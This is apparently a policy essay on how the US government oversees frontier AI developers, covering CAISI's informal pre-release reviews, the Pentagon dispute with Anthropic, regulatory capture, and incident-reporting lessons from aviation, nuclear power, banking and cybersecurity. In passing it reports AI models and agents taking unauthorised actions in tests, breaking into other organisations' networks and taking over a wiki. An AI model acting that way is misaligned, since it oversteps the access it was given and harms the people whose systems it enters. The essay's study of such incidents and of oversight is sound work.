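OpenAI spent a month showing GPT-5.6 to the government before release. It thought it might have to stagger the launch, but did not expect officials to approve each customer and limit the first group to about twenty, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Sources cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos* say Lutnick called Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to warn him against releasing the model publicly without prior approval. OpenAI began a limited preview on 26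 June. CAISI ran more tests while OpenAI's experts stayed in Washington to answer questions, and OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July.

The White House denies approving anything. "No such permission is required or granted," an official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), adding that companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model. This seems legally correct, since the June order rules out licensing and no public order required OpenAI to wait.

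The people involved nevertheless talked as if permission was needed. OpenAI said it had received a green light (Fortune, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials*). Altman told staff in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer" (quoted in Gold, 2026, *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*). Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5" (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). Lutnick's remark is the weakest evidence, because the export order had created a real licence requirement for Fable that somebody had to lift. OpenAI's case is stronger evidence because it was under no such order. However, OpenAI described the process more mildly to Roytburg and Nolan (2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*), saying that it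 shared customers' names and the government gave feedback.

The claim that voluntary contact had become compulsory is broadly correct for those two weeks. OpenAI could have refused the White House's request, but two weeks earlier the government had shut down its rival Anthropic's best models with almost no explanation. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, calls the result an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules. Critics also point out that it had no published criteria and no way to appeal, which a licensing law would normally provide. The companies weren't sure who was in charge, since the White House had made the request to OpenAI and the Commerce Department had issued the order to Anthropic.

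There has been less evidence since then. OpenAI submitted its Astra model under the August framework, but no developer has publicly refused a review, so nobody knows what would happen to one that did.

Neither company objected to testing itself. Altman thought extensive safety testing was reasonable but said "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers". Anthropic wants the government to have the power to block unsafe releases if a statute sets out a fair and transparent process. Altman also said that OpenAI had made changes during the talks but did not describe them, so outsiders cannot judge whether the delay made GPT-5.6 any safer.

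### The Pentagon's designation

Anthropic was already in a separate dispute with the Pentagon. In February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asked the company to drop its restrictions on using Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and it refused. In March the government declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, which allowed the government to stop contractors from using the company's products. Anthropic says this has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

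In August a federal court in California threw out one designation as unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public statements, but on 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

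This dispute is about terms of sale, and a White House official told Axios that it was unrelated to the June controls. Contact with other parts of the government continued. The National Security Agency was using Mythos despite the designation, according to The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models*.

Still, the case gives companies a reason to be careful about what they tell officials. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the appeals court counted the model's supposed refusals of government tasks against Anthropic, although the company had later resolved those problems. Foretek's *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (2026) reports that in November a think tank aligned with President Trump urged the full court to leave the ruling alone, citing Anthropic's own statements about the dangers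 of frontier AI. A lawyer for Calder, the fictional developer, might reasonably warn engineers that a frank account of a model's faults could be used in a brief against the company.

### Whether pressure keeps bad news in

Suppose Calder finds a serious jailbreak in a model that is already on sale. Let *T* be what it loses by telling the government, *F* what it loses if the government finds out some other way, and *p* the chance of that happening. If Calder cares only about money, it will tell the government only when

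*T* < *pF*.

If a developer has a 40% chance of being caught staying silent, and telling the government would lead to a shutdown that costs $100 million, silence has the lower expected cost unless being caught would cost more than $250 million. If the government would impose the same shutdown either way, with no added penalty for silence, then silence always looks cheaper because the developer might not be caught.

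A government that wants companies to volunteer bad news therefore needs a mild way to respond when they do. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the lawyer Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite recommended a pyramid of responses. Regulators start with persuasion, move up through warnings and fines if a company doesn't cooperate, and take away its licence only as a last resort. In June, American officials had very few options between persuasion and a shutdown. Sources complained to Axios that the government had hastily used a blunt instrument instead of a scalpel.

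OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face break-in less than two weeks after GPT-5.6 went on sale, and Anthropic disclosed its three break-ins a month after getting Fable back. Fear alone doesn't explain these disclosures, and there is no public record of either company losing market access because of them.

But these were big incidents, and one victim had already raised the alarm. Developers would probably first stop making small remarks on routine calls, such as an engineer's comment that a half-trained model is surprisingly good at finding flaws. Nobody outside the call would notice. OpenAI did stay publicly silent about DseWiki for weeks, but it blamed confusion over categories, and nothing links that silence to the June events. Nobody has compared what developers told officials before and after the shutdown.

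The events of June may also have given companies a reason to contact the government sooner. The cabinet heard the news about Fable from Amazon. A developer that expects a partner to make such a call therefore has a higher *p* and might do better to contact the government first.

### An office that depends on the companies it tests

CAISI received $10 million from Congress in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years. A federal loan brings its funds for the year to about $15 million. UK AISI has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. IFP, a think tank that favours expanding the office, estimates that CAISI would need $84 million a year to carry out all its tasks under the administration's AI Action Plan, and $26 million for a minimal version.

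Computing power is part of the problem. OpenAI spent the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on A100 chips searching automatically for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, according to *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). At an assumed $2 an hour, this one kind of test on one family of models would cost $1.4 million, nearly a tenth of CAISI's funds for the year. Anthropic's offer of computing power would help, but it would also let the company influence how thoroughly the government tests its models.

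The office's legal position is just as weak. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* explains that the office is industry's main contact because Lutnick designated it. A later secretary could withdraw that designation, and the companies can leave their testing agreements at any time. A tester that depends on being invited back has a reason to be tactful, a concern METR acknowledged about its own report on OpenAI.

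CAISI has little power inside the government either. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the shutdown, but that its work had little influence on the decision. Senior officials and business leaders with influence over the president argued that decision out among themselves. Transformer also notes that the companies' published documents on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. The comparison may be unfair, because some of CAISI's findings could be classified.

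In June the House science committee unanimously advanced a bill to write CAISI into law with $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the office needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The right-leaning America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* also calls for Congress to authorise CAISI, partly to protect its mission from political turnover. The bill would make the office harder to abolish, but CAISI would mostly continue its present work, so it would still depend on companies for access.

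### Testers who come from the companies

Most people who understand frontier models well enough to test them learned how they work at a developer. Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, previously led model alignment work at OpenAI. The ordinary federal pay scale tops out at about $195,000, far less than the companies pay. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wants CAISI to recruit talented people for "tours of duty".

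A tester on a temporary posting who hopes to work for a developer afterwards has a reason to go easy on it. But a tester who used to work for a developer knows where it is likely to have cut corners. No public evidence shows that a CAISI tester has softened a finding, but outsiders couldn't tell if one had while the office publishes nothing.

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run CAISI. Burns gave up valuable Anthropic stock and moved across the country for the job, but held it for only four days. The White House removed him after realising that he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. A department official told The Daily Signal only that the department had decided to move in a different direction.

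If the worry was a conflict of interest, giving up the stock had already dealt with much of it. Christiano did not lose his job over his years at OpenAI, which suggests that the objection was to Anthropic specifically. Applying the same rule to former staff of every developer would protect the office better and would not deter good candidates who had worked for a company out of favour.

### When the people change

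Chris Fall, who replaced Burns, resigned after three months. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, then took over as acting head. Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, then national cyber director, to help manage the office, according to a report relayed by CNA. By November officials had asked the office's staff to report informally to the White House, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. Some critics fear that the White House will tone down findings to suit the industry, while supporters hope for more attention and perhaps more money.

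The office's purpose has changed too. When Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute as CAISI in June 2025, he complained that national security had been used as a pretext for "censorship and regulations" (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). One advantage of informal contact is that the new administration was able to renegotiate the testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic instead of scrapping them. But either company's obligations could have shrunk without the public knowing.

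Personal relations mattered on the company's side as well. Fortune (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, reduced friction by taking a hands-off role in the June talks, while the co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, did not usually deal with AI policy but had helped to reopen communication with Anthropic. One source told Axios that the solution might simply be an "attitude fix" that left everyone feeling "safe, secure and happy". Attitude is a poor basis for deciding whether hundreds of millions of people can use a product. A smaller developer might not have had a co-founder to send or enough money to wait, as Anthropic did.

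### Capture and a third party in the room

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of regulatory capture in 1971. A rule may be worth a lot of money to a few companies and cost each member of the public very little, so the companies work much harder to shape it. Later writers added subtler causes. An agency may depend on companies for information, or its staff may come to share the companies' view of what is reasonable.

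Ayres and Braithwaite noticed that repeated meetings, regulatory discretion and mutual trust help a regulator and a company to cooperate, but also help them to collude. CAISI's contact with developers has all three features, and most of it is private. That makes the office vulnerable to capture but doesn't show that it has been captured. Politicians overrode the testers in June, but that is a different problem from capture. OpenAI has lobbied for a bigger CAISI budget, which would make sense whether it wanted the office to be better at testing or to feel indebted to OpenAI.

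Their remedy, which they called tripartism, is to bring in a third party such as a public-interest group. The group sees everything the regulator sees, sits in on negotiations with the company, and has the same right as the regulator to sue the company, so it can expose a violation or sue over it if the regulator lets it pass. Because companies could capture the group as well, other groups must be able to compete for its place.

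Under tripartism, a third group watches the government as well as the company. The embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI don't fill this role, because the company chooses them and they watch only the company. During the talks over GPT-5.6, such a group could have told the public whether officials were approving customers or merely commenting on a list.

Secrecy is the obvious difficulty, because neither the National Security Agency nor OpenAI would want a campaign group reading classified test results or unreleased designs. A compromise would be to give a few of the group's members security clearance and let them publish only the dates of meetings, what each side asked for, and whether they objected. The right to sue would be of little use for now, because no federal law requires developers to report to CAISI.

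Defenders of close contact reply that a small agency learns from it, which is a strong argument. IFP points out that competition keeps much of the knowledge about frontier models inside the companies. A tester who kept a proper distance would therefore be independent but badly informed. CAISI could question the people who had built GPT-5.6, and no published paper could have replaced that access.

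Britain's experience suggests that an agency can be close to developers and still embarrass them. UK AISI also relies on companies' consent, but in August it reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions during its tests. It has far more staff than CAISI, and its government lets it publish. Finding problems may not be enough, as the bank supervisors who saw them and did not act showed, but publishing them at least lets others press for action. Money and permission to publish would probably help CAISI more than holding fewer meetings with developers. On 30 June, Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the White House to let the office resume publishing (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

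## What aviation, nuclear power, banking and cybersecurity show

Airlines, nuclear plants, banks and computer network operators all have regular contact with the US government, though on very different terms. They have had decades to learn what makes people tell officials about their own failures and what officials then do about those failures.

### Aviation: reporting to someone who can't punish you

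In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no channel for warning TWA's. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could ground them. So in 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, began collecting the reports instead.

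NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System still works in much the same way. A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude fills in a form describing what happened. NASA's analysts, many of them retired pilots and controllers, read it and sometimes phone the pilot with questions. They then remove the names and add the account to a public database. If the report reveals an urgent hazard, such as a confusing runway sign, they alert whoever can fix it. According to the system's newsletter, *CALLBACK*, anyone may report, and controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and drone operators do so as well as pilots.

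The FAA may not use a pilot's report to NASA to punish the pilot, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of a violation another way, it can still record it, but it will waive the penalty if the pilot reported the violation to NASA within ten days. The waiver covers only inadvertent mistakes, and applies only if the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.

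Calder, the fictional developer, had to weigh the consequences of telling the government about a jailbreak against those of being caught. A pilot deciding whether to report a mistake to NASA has a much easier choice. Reporting carries almost no risk, because NASA removes the pilot's name, and it reduces the consequences if the pilot is caught. A pilot who has made an honest mistake therefore has good reason to file a report that evening.

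NASA says its Aviation Safety Reporting System receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in total. NASA can't order anyone to act on them. The FAA and the airlines decide what to change.

Accident reporting is separate and compulsory. An aircraft's operator must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) of an accident, or of certain serious incidents such as a fire in flight, and must file a written report within ten days of an accident. The board can demand evidence, and it publishes its conclusions. In its annual report for 2025, the NTSB counted 242 domestic investigations, across all kinds of transport, to which it had sent staff. That year it finished investigating the Alaska Airlines jet that lost a panel in mid-air, and found that four bolts had been missing when the airline received the aircraft. The board cannot force anyone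 to follow its recommendations, but the FAA can turn them into rules.

Flying has become far safer since 1976, but better engines, cockpit warnings and training all contributed, and nobody can say how many crashes the confidential reports prevented. The number of reports is also a poor measure of danger, since it may rise only because more people are reporting. ACSF (2026), a charter-safety foundation, considers the data from a similar scheme good enough to show where risk is concentrated, but not to measure how much the risk has changed.

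### Nuclear power: an inspector with a desk in the plant

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has posted its own resident inspectors at nuclear plants since the late 1970s, rather than relying on people to report problems. It expanded the programme after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Each of the country's fifty or so sites normally has at least two inspectors.

Resident inspectors work full time at the plant, in an office that the owner must provide free of charge. They read the control-room logs, sit in on planning meetings, watch safety tests and walk round the equipment. Long-standing NRC rules require the owner to give them the same immediate access as regular employees, and forbid staff to warn one another that an inspector is coming. The NRC moves inspectors to another site after some years to keep them from growing too close to the people they inspect.

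Plant owners must also report events themselves, by phoning the NRC within an hour of declaring an emergency and within four or eight hours of many lesser events. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, describes how the commission uses such reports to choose where to inspect more closely. If an owner doesn't fix a problem, the NRC can fine it, publish the violation, or suspend or revoke the licence the plant needs to run. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the commission to rewrite its regulations within 18 months, so details such as the deadlines may change.

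A plant owner gains little by hiding a leak that a resident inspector may walk past the next morning. But inspectors see only a sample of what goes on, and their presence did not prevent the worst lapse since Three Mile Island. In March 2002, workers making repairs at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a steel lining about a centimetre thick still held back the cooling water. The corrosion had gone on for years while resident inspectors were at the plant.

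The NRC could also have found the hole sooner. In 2001 its staff suspected cracks at plants of this type and drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse for inspection by the end of December. The commission instead agreed to let it run until mid-February. Its inspector general later concluded that a wish to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown had strongly influenced that decision. The owner had also given the NRC inaccurate information about its earlier inspections, and paid a fine of more than $5 million for doing so.

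Davis-Besse was an exception in a good record. No American power reactor has melted down since 1979. But inspectors missed the danger at Davis-Besse despite constant access, and the NRC didn't promptly use its power to close the plant.

### Banking: thirty-one findings and no remedy

Large banks have closer contact with their regulator than companies in the other three industries do. The Federal Reserve assigns each large bank it supervises a team of examiners who work on that bank all year. Examiners can see any record they ask for, and lying to them is a crime. When they find a weakness, they issue a formal finding that the bank must address. If the bank doesn't, they can lower its rating, negotiate a written agreement (a memorandum of understanding), and eventually impose fines or remove executives. Nearly all of this is confidential, and a bank may not publish its own rating.

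Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups, had all this supervision and still collapsed on 10 March 2023. It had tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and put much of the new money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. Most of its deposits were too large for government insurance to cover in full, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. On 9 March they withdrew more than $40 billion, and managers expected to lose another $100 billion the next day, for a total of about 85% of the bank's deposits.

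In its review of the failure, the Federal Reserve (2023) put most of the blame on the bank's management, but also found that its own supervisors "failed to take forceful enough action". Supervisors already knew of problems at the bank. It had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's summary. In November 2021 supervisors issued six findings about how the bank managed its cash, but kept rating its cash position as satisfactory. Examiners noted weaknesses in how it handled interest-rate risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but at first raised them with the bank only as advice. Supervisors did not lower any rating until August 2022.

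The clearest example of the delay is the memorandum of understanding, which supervisors spent more than seven months preparing and had not delivered when the bank failed. They had dropped an earlier memorandum about the bank's computer systems because they thought policymakers wouldn't pursue it.

Why supervisors were so slow is still disputed. The 2023 review blamed a search for consensus and a policy shift after 2018 that put staff under pressure to reduce the burden on banks and gather more evidence before acting. Planned supervision hours for the bank also fell by more than 40% between 2017 and 2020, while it was growing fast, and its supervisory team did not grow from about eight people to twenty until 2021.

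In September 2026, *Speech by Vice Chair for Supervision Bowman on initial findings* (Bowman, 2026) announced the first results of a new outside review. The review found that supervisors knew or should have known about the main weaknesses by March 2022. *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (NBC Palm Springs, 2026) reports that the review blamed unclear authority and a "culture of risk aversion", in which some staff thought it safer to do nothing unless they were certain. The review rejected the idea that the 2018 rule changes, or any directive from Randal Quarles, then the head of supervision, had caused the delays.

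Senators have also questioned the new review's independence, objecting in a letter on the website of the Senate Banking Committee (2026) that the consulting firm behind it appeared to be "deeply connected" to Quarles. The Fed has not released the full report. Still, the two reviews agree more than the political argument about them suggests. The 2023 review also found no formal policy directing staff to hold back, only that staff felt a change in culture, and both reviews conclude that supervisors had the information and acted too late.

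They disagree more sharply about whether the supervisors had concentrated on the right problems. In an October speech, Michelle Bowman counted 54 findings between 2019 and the failure and said none had addressed the core financial risks, according to The Ritz Herald's *Fed’s Bowman Calls for Clearer Accountability in Bank Supervision After SVB Lessons*. That seems to conflict with the six findings on cash management and another in November 2022 on the bank's interest-rate models. Bowman may mean that those findings criticised the bank's procedures instead of telling it to hold more cash or fewer long-term bonds. If so, the distinction is useful for anyone overseeing AI developers, because a company can answer a finding about its paperwork without becoming safer.

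The Fed now requires monthly reports in which examiners can raise concerns directly with senior supervisors. It is also reorganising supervision into five regions, each with one accountable leader, according to Hogan Lovells Cadwalader's *FRB Vice Chair For Supervision Bowman Announces Five-Region Supervisory Structure* (2026). Both changes address what happens after an examiner notices a problem, which is where supervision of Silicon Valley Bank failed.

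### Cybersecurity: one law that keeps expiring and another that hasn't started

Companies under cyberattack can help one another by sharing what they learn, such as the address an attack came from or the flaw it exploited. Their lawyers used to worry that sharing would expose them to lawsuits. To address this, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields companies from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share such information with the government or each other. Agencies must keep the information out of public-records releases and may use it only for limited purposes, mainly cybersecurity, according to Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025). Sharing is voluntary, and the law gives officials no recourse if a company chooses not to share.

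The law's protections have lapsed twice, first when their original ten-year term ended on 30 September 2025 and again briefly early in 2026. Congress ended the first lapse that November, and the protections now run only until 11 December 2026. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026) reports that the House version of the annual defence bill would extend them through 2035. Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has blocked a long renewal because he wants it to include limits on government pressure over online speech. On 3 December the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took the first step towards a vote on a package that may include the defence bill (Richman, *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*, 2026).

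The lapses in legal protection have so far had less effect than the law's supporters feared. Michael Daniel, who runs an alliance of companies that exchange threat information, said in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that he had not seen "too much change". Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026) also describes the effect of the first lapse as limited. But companies that already trusted one another had reason to expect that Congress would restore their protection, and it renewed the law retroactively in February 2026. Daniel thinks the uncertainty may have put off newcomers, which is the more relevant worry for AI because much of the sharing there is new.

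Some AI programmes already depend on the law. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reports that industry groups wrote to Congress in July to say that GOLD EAGLE, the government's clearinghouse for software flaws, would be at risk without it. The law's definitions probably cover a specific flaw that Calder's model has found in a power company's software, but it is less clear that they cover a general warning that the model is good at finding such flaws. Daniel thinks the current text could cover much of what AI requires, but would like Congress to add newer threats such as distillation attacks, in which a rival copies a model by training on its answers.

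In March 2022, the US Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which will make reporting compulsory for companies in sectors such as energy, health and finance. They will have 72 hours to report a substantial cyber incident to CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. An expert quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *US* (2026) estimates that the law will cover about 316,000 organisations.

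CIRCIA gives companies a legal incentive to report cyber incidents on their own. Regulators may not use a report filed under the act as the sole basis for action against the company that filed it. If a company does not report, CISA can issue a subpoena, ask the courts to enforce it, and pass what it learns to regulators or prosecutors.

Nobody knows yet whether this works, because the duty has not taken effect. CISA missed the legal deadline of October 2025 for its final rule, then its own targets of May and September 2026. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form as CIRCIA Rule Awaits White House* (2026) reports that CISA sent the rule to the White House for review on 1 October and that the review was still under way in November. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the expected effective date. Part of the delay came from companies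 that objected to the draft. Mondaq's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity On Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026) recounts their complaints that it covered too many firms, duplicated other reporting duties and would flood CISA with reports of trivial incidents.

CIRCIA would also miss much of what happened in 2026, because it makes the organisation that suffers an incident responsible for reporting it. If Calder's agent breaks into a hospital supplier, the supplier may have to report the break-in within 72 hours but may not know that an AI model was responsible.

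### What RAND found in seven industries

Mitch and colleagues studied seven American security regimes, including those for nuclear plants, chemical plants, health records, payment cards and the electric grid, for lessons for AI developers. They concluded that such a regime needs a capable body in charge, clear requirements, a way to check compliance, and consequences for failure. When one of these was weak, companies complied less.

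The power grid is their best example of a voluntary scheme that fell short. After a blackout in 1965 cut power to about 30 million people, the electricity industry set up a council to write voluntary standards. Some companies didn't fully follow them, and the council itself asked for legal powers. Congress made the standards enforceable in 2005, two years after the largest blackout in the grid's history.

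In two other cases, companies vouched for themselves. Health-care providers at first assessed their own compliance with the law on medical records, and when officials began to audit a sample, they found many organisations without basic safeguards. Audits of defence contractors in 2019 found similar gaps, including a lack of multi-factor authentication. The rules were already binding in both cases, so the gaps show that somebody needs to check compliance.

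Checking costs money that governments often don't provide. The number of staff investigating breaches of medical records fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023, and was as low as 60 at one point, while breaches and complaints rose sharply. Heavy punishment was rare in all these regimes. Officials usually gave a company a plan and a deadline for fixing the problem, and reserved fines for serious or repeated failures.

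For AI, Mitch and colleagues sketch four options, from voluntary cooperation to a law with inspections and fines. Under the strictest, developers would report significant security incidents within 72 hours and send a quarterly summary of lesser ones, such as failed break-ins. They rate voluntary cooperation lowest for security and compliance, but also least burdensome for companies. These ratings are informed judgement, because there was too little public data to tell which regimes had produced the best security. They also spoke to few people then working at AI companies.

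### Does voluntary reporting need compulsion behind it?

People who want reporting laws for AI often argue that voluntary reporting works in other industries because it is backed by a compulsory system. The four cases support this only for some kinds of information.

In aviation, pilots file safety reports with NASA partly because doing so can spare them a penalty. That waiver has value only because the FAA can suspend their licences. If the FAA lost that power, pilots would have less reason to report, though many presumably still would out of concern for safety. When the FAA collected the reports itself, pilots held back, so the threat of a penalty worked better once a separate agency received them.

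Companies have shared information about cybersecurity threats for a decade without any general duty to report, and they continued even when their legal protection lapsed. Most of this information is about attackers, and a bank that warns others about a criminal group expects useful warnings in return. Pilots who report mistakes, by contrast, are disclosing their own failures. AI developers have both kinds of information to share. They already warn each other about attempts to steal their models or get round their safeguards, and they probably need little compulsion to do that. Aviation is the better guide for reports of a developer's own failures, such as its model breaking into someone else's network.

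Nuclear power and banking are less useful as evidence about voluntary reporting, because little of the contact is voluntary, but they show that compulsion isn't enough. The NRC could have closed Davis-Besse, and the Federal Reserve could have lowered Silicon Valley Bank's ratings a year earlier. In each case officials had a warning and the legal power to act on it, but they waited. A law that forced Calder to tell CAISI everything would achieve little if CAISI's officials lacked the authority or the courage to act on what they learned.

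### What could carry over to AI developers

Resident inspectors are much more practical for AI than for most industries because there are so few companies. If the government placed four inspectors at each of the six companies that signed the Accord, the 24 inspectors would cost $8.4 million a year, assuming $350,000 each including overheads. That is less than Congress now gives CAISI. The NRC recovers nearly all its costs through compulsory fees on the companies it regulates. Under the same arrangement, AI developers would pay for their inspectors but could not choose or dismiss them, whereas they can choose and dismiss embedded evaluators.

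But an AI inspector would have a harder job than a nuclear inspector, who can walk round a plant and see a puddle. Anthropic's break-ins were buried in hundreds of millions of transcripts, and most of what its models do leaves no trace that a visitor would notice. AI inspectors would need the right to search the company's records themselves, and the skill to do it.

A small industry also makes anonymous reporting by companies nearly impossible. NASA can hide an airline's identity by removing its name from a report about a missed altitude, because thousands of flights could fit the description. If a public database described a developer whose agents had taken over a German wiki, people in the field would guess the company. But NASA takes its reports from individuals, and that could also work for AI. The largest developers employ thousands of people, so a neutral body could accept an engineer's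 account of a near miss, remove the details that identify the engineer and pass the rest to CAISI or the AI Office.

A scheme for AI engineers would need to offer a different reward, because they have no licence for a regulator to suspend. They are more likely to fear losing their job or breaking a confidentiality agreement, so the scheme would need to protect them from their employer. For companies, the closest equivalent to the pilot's waiver would be a reduced fine for reporting within a few days. The AI Office could offer that, but CAISI could not because it does not impose fines.

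A more basic obstacle is that there is no agreed measure of how dangerous an AI model is. By contrast, everyone in aviation knows what it means to be 500 feet too low, and bank examiners can compare a bank's cash with its likely withdrawals. Mitch and colleagues would sort AI developers by the computing power they use in training, which is easy to count but only a rough guide to what a model can do. Even an agreed measure can mislead. By one of the Fed's standard ratios, Silicon Valley Bank seemed to have unusually stable funding, because the ratio did not account for how many of its deposits were large and uninsured. Until better measures exist, it makes more sense to base AI reporting on events, such as a model reaching a system it was not supposed to reach, than on a score.

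Close supervision is compatible with secrecy, since nuclear inspectors and bank examiners both handle information that could do great harm if it leaked. The NRC publishes most of its safety inspection reports but withholds details that would help a saboteur. Bank examiners have good reason to disclose less, because news of a poor rating could start a run. The public learned of Silicon Valley Bank's 31 open findings only after the bank had failed. AI developers face no equivalent of a bank run, so the NRC's practice is the better model for CAISI.

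The speed of change is the hardest problem to solve by copying other industries. The guidance on computer security for American chemical plants went more than ten years without an update, according to Mitch and colleagues, and Congress then let the whole programme expire in 2023. Congress passed CIRCIA before ChatGPT existed, and the law's reporting duty has still not begun. Even the Fed, which was in contact with Silicon Valley Bank all year round, did not plan to give the bank its first official stress test until 2024, although growth had moved it into a stricter category in June 2021. An AI developer with the same grace period could release several generations of models before its first test.
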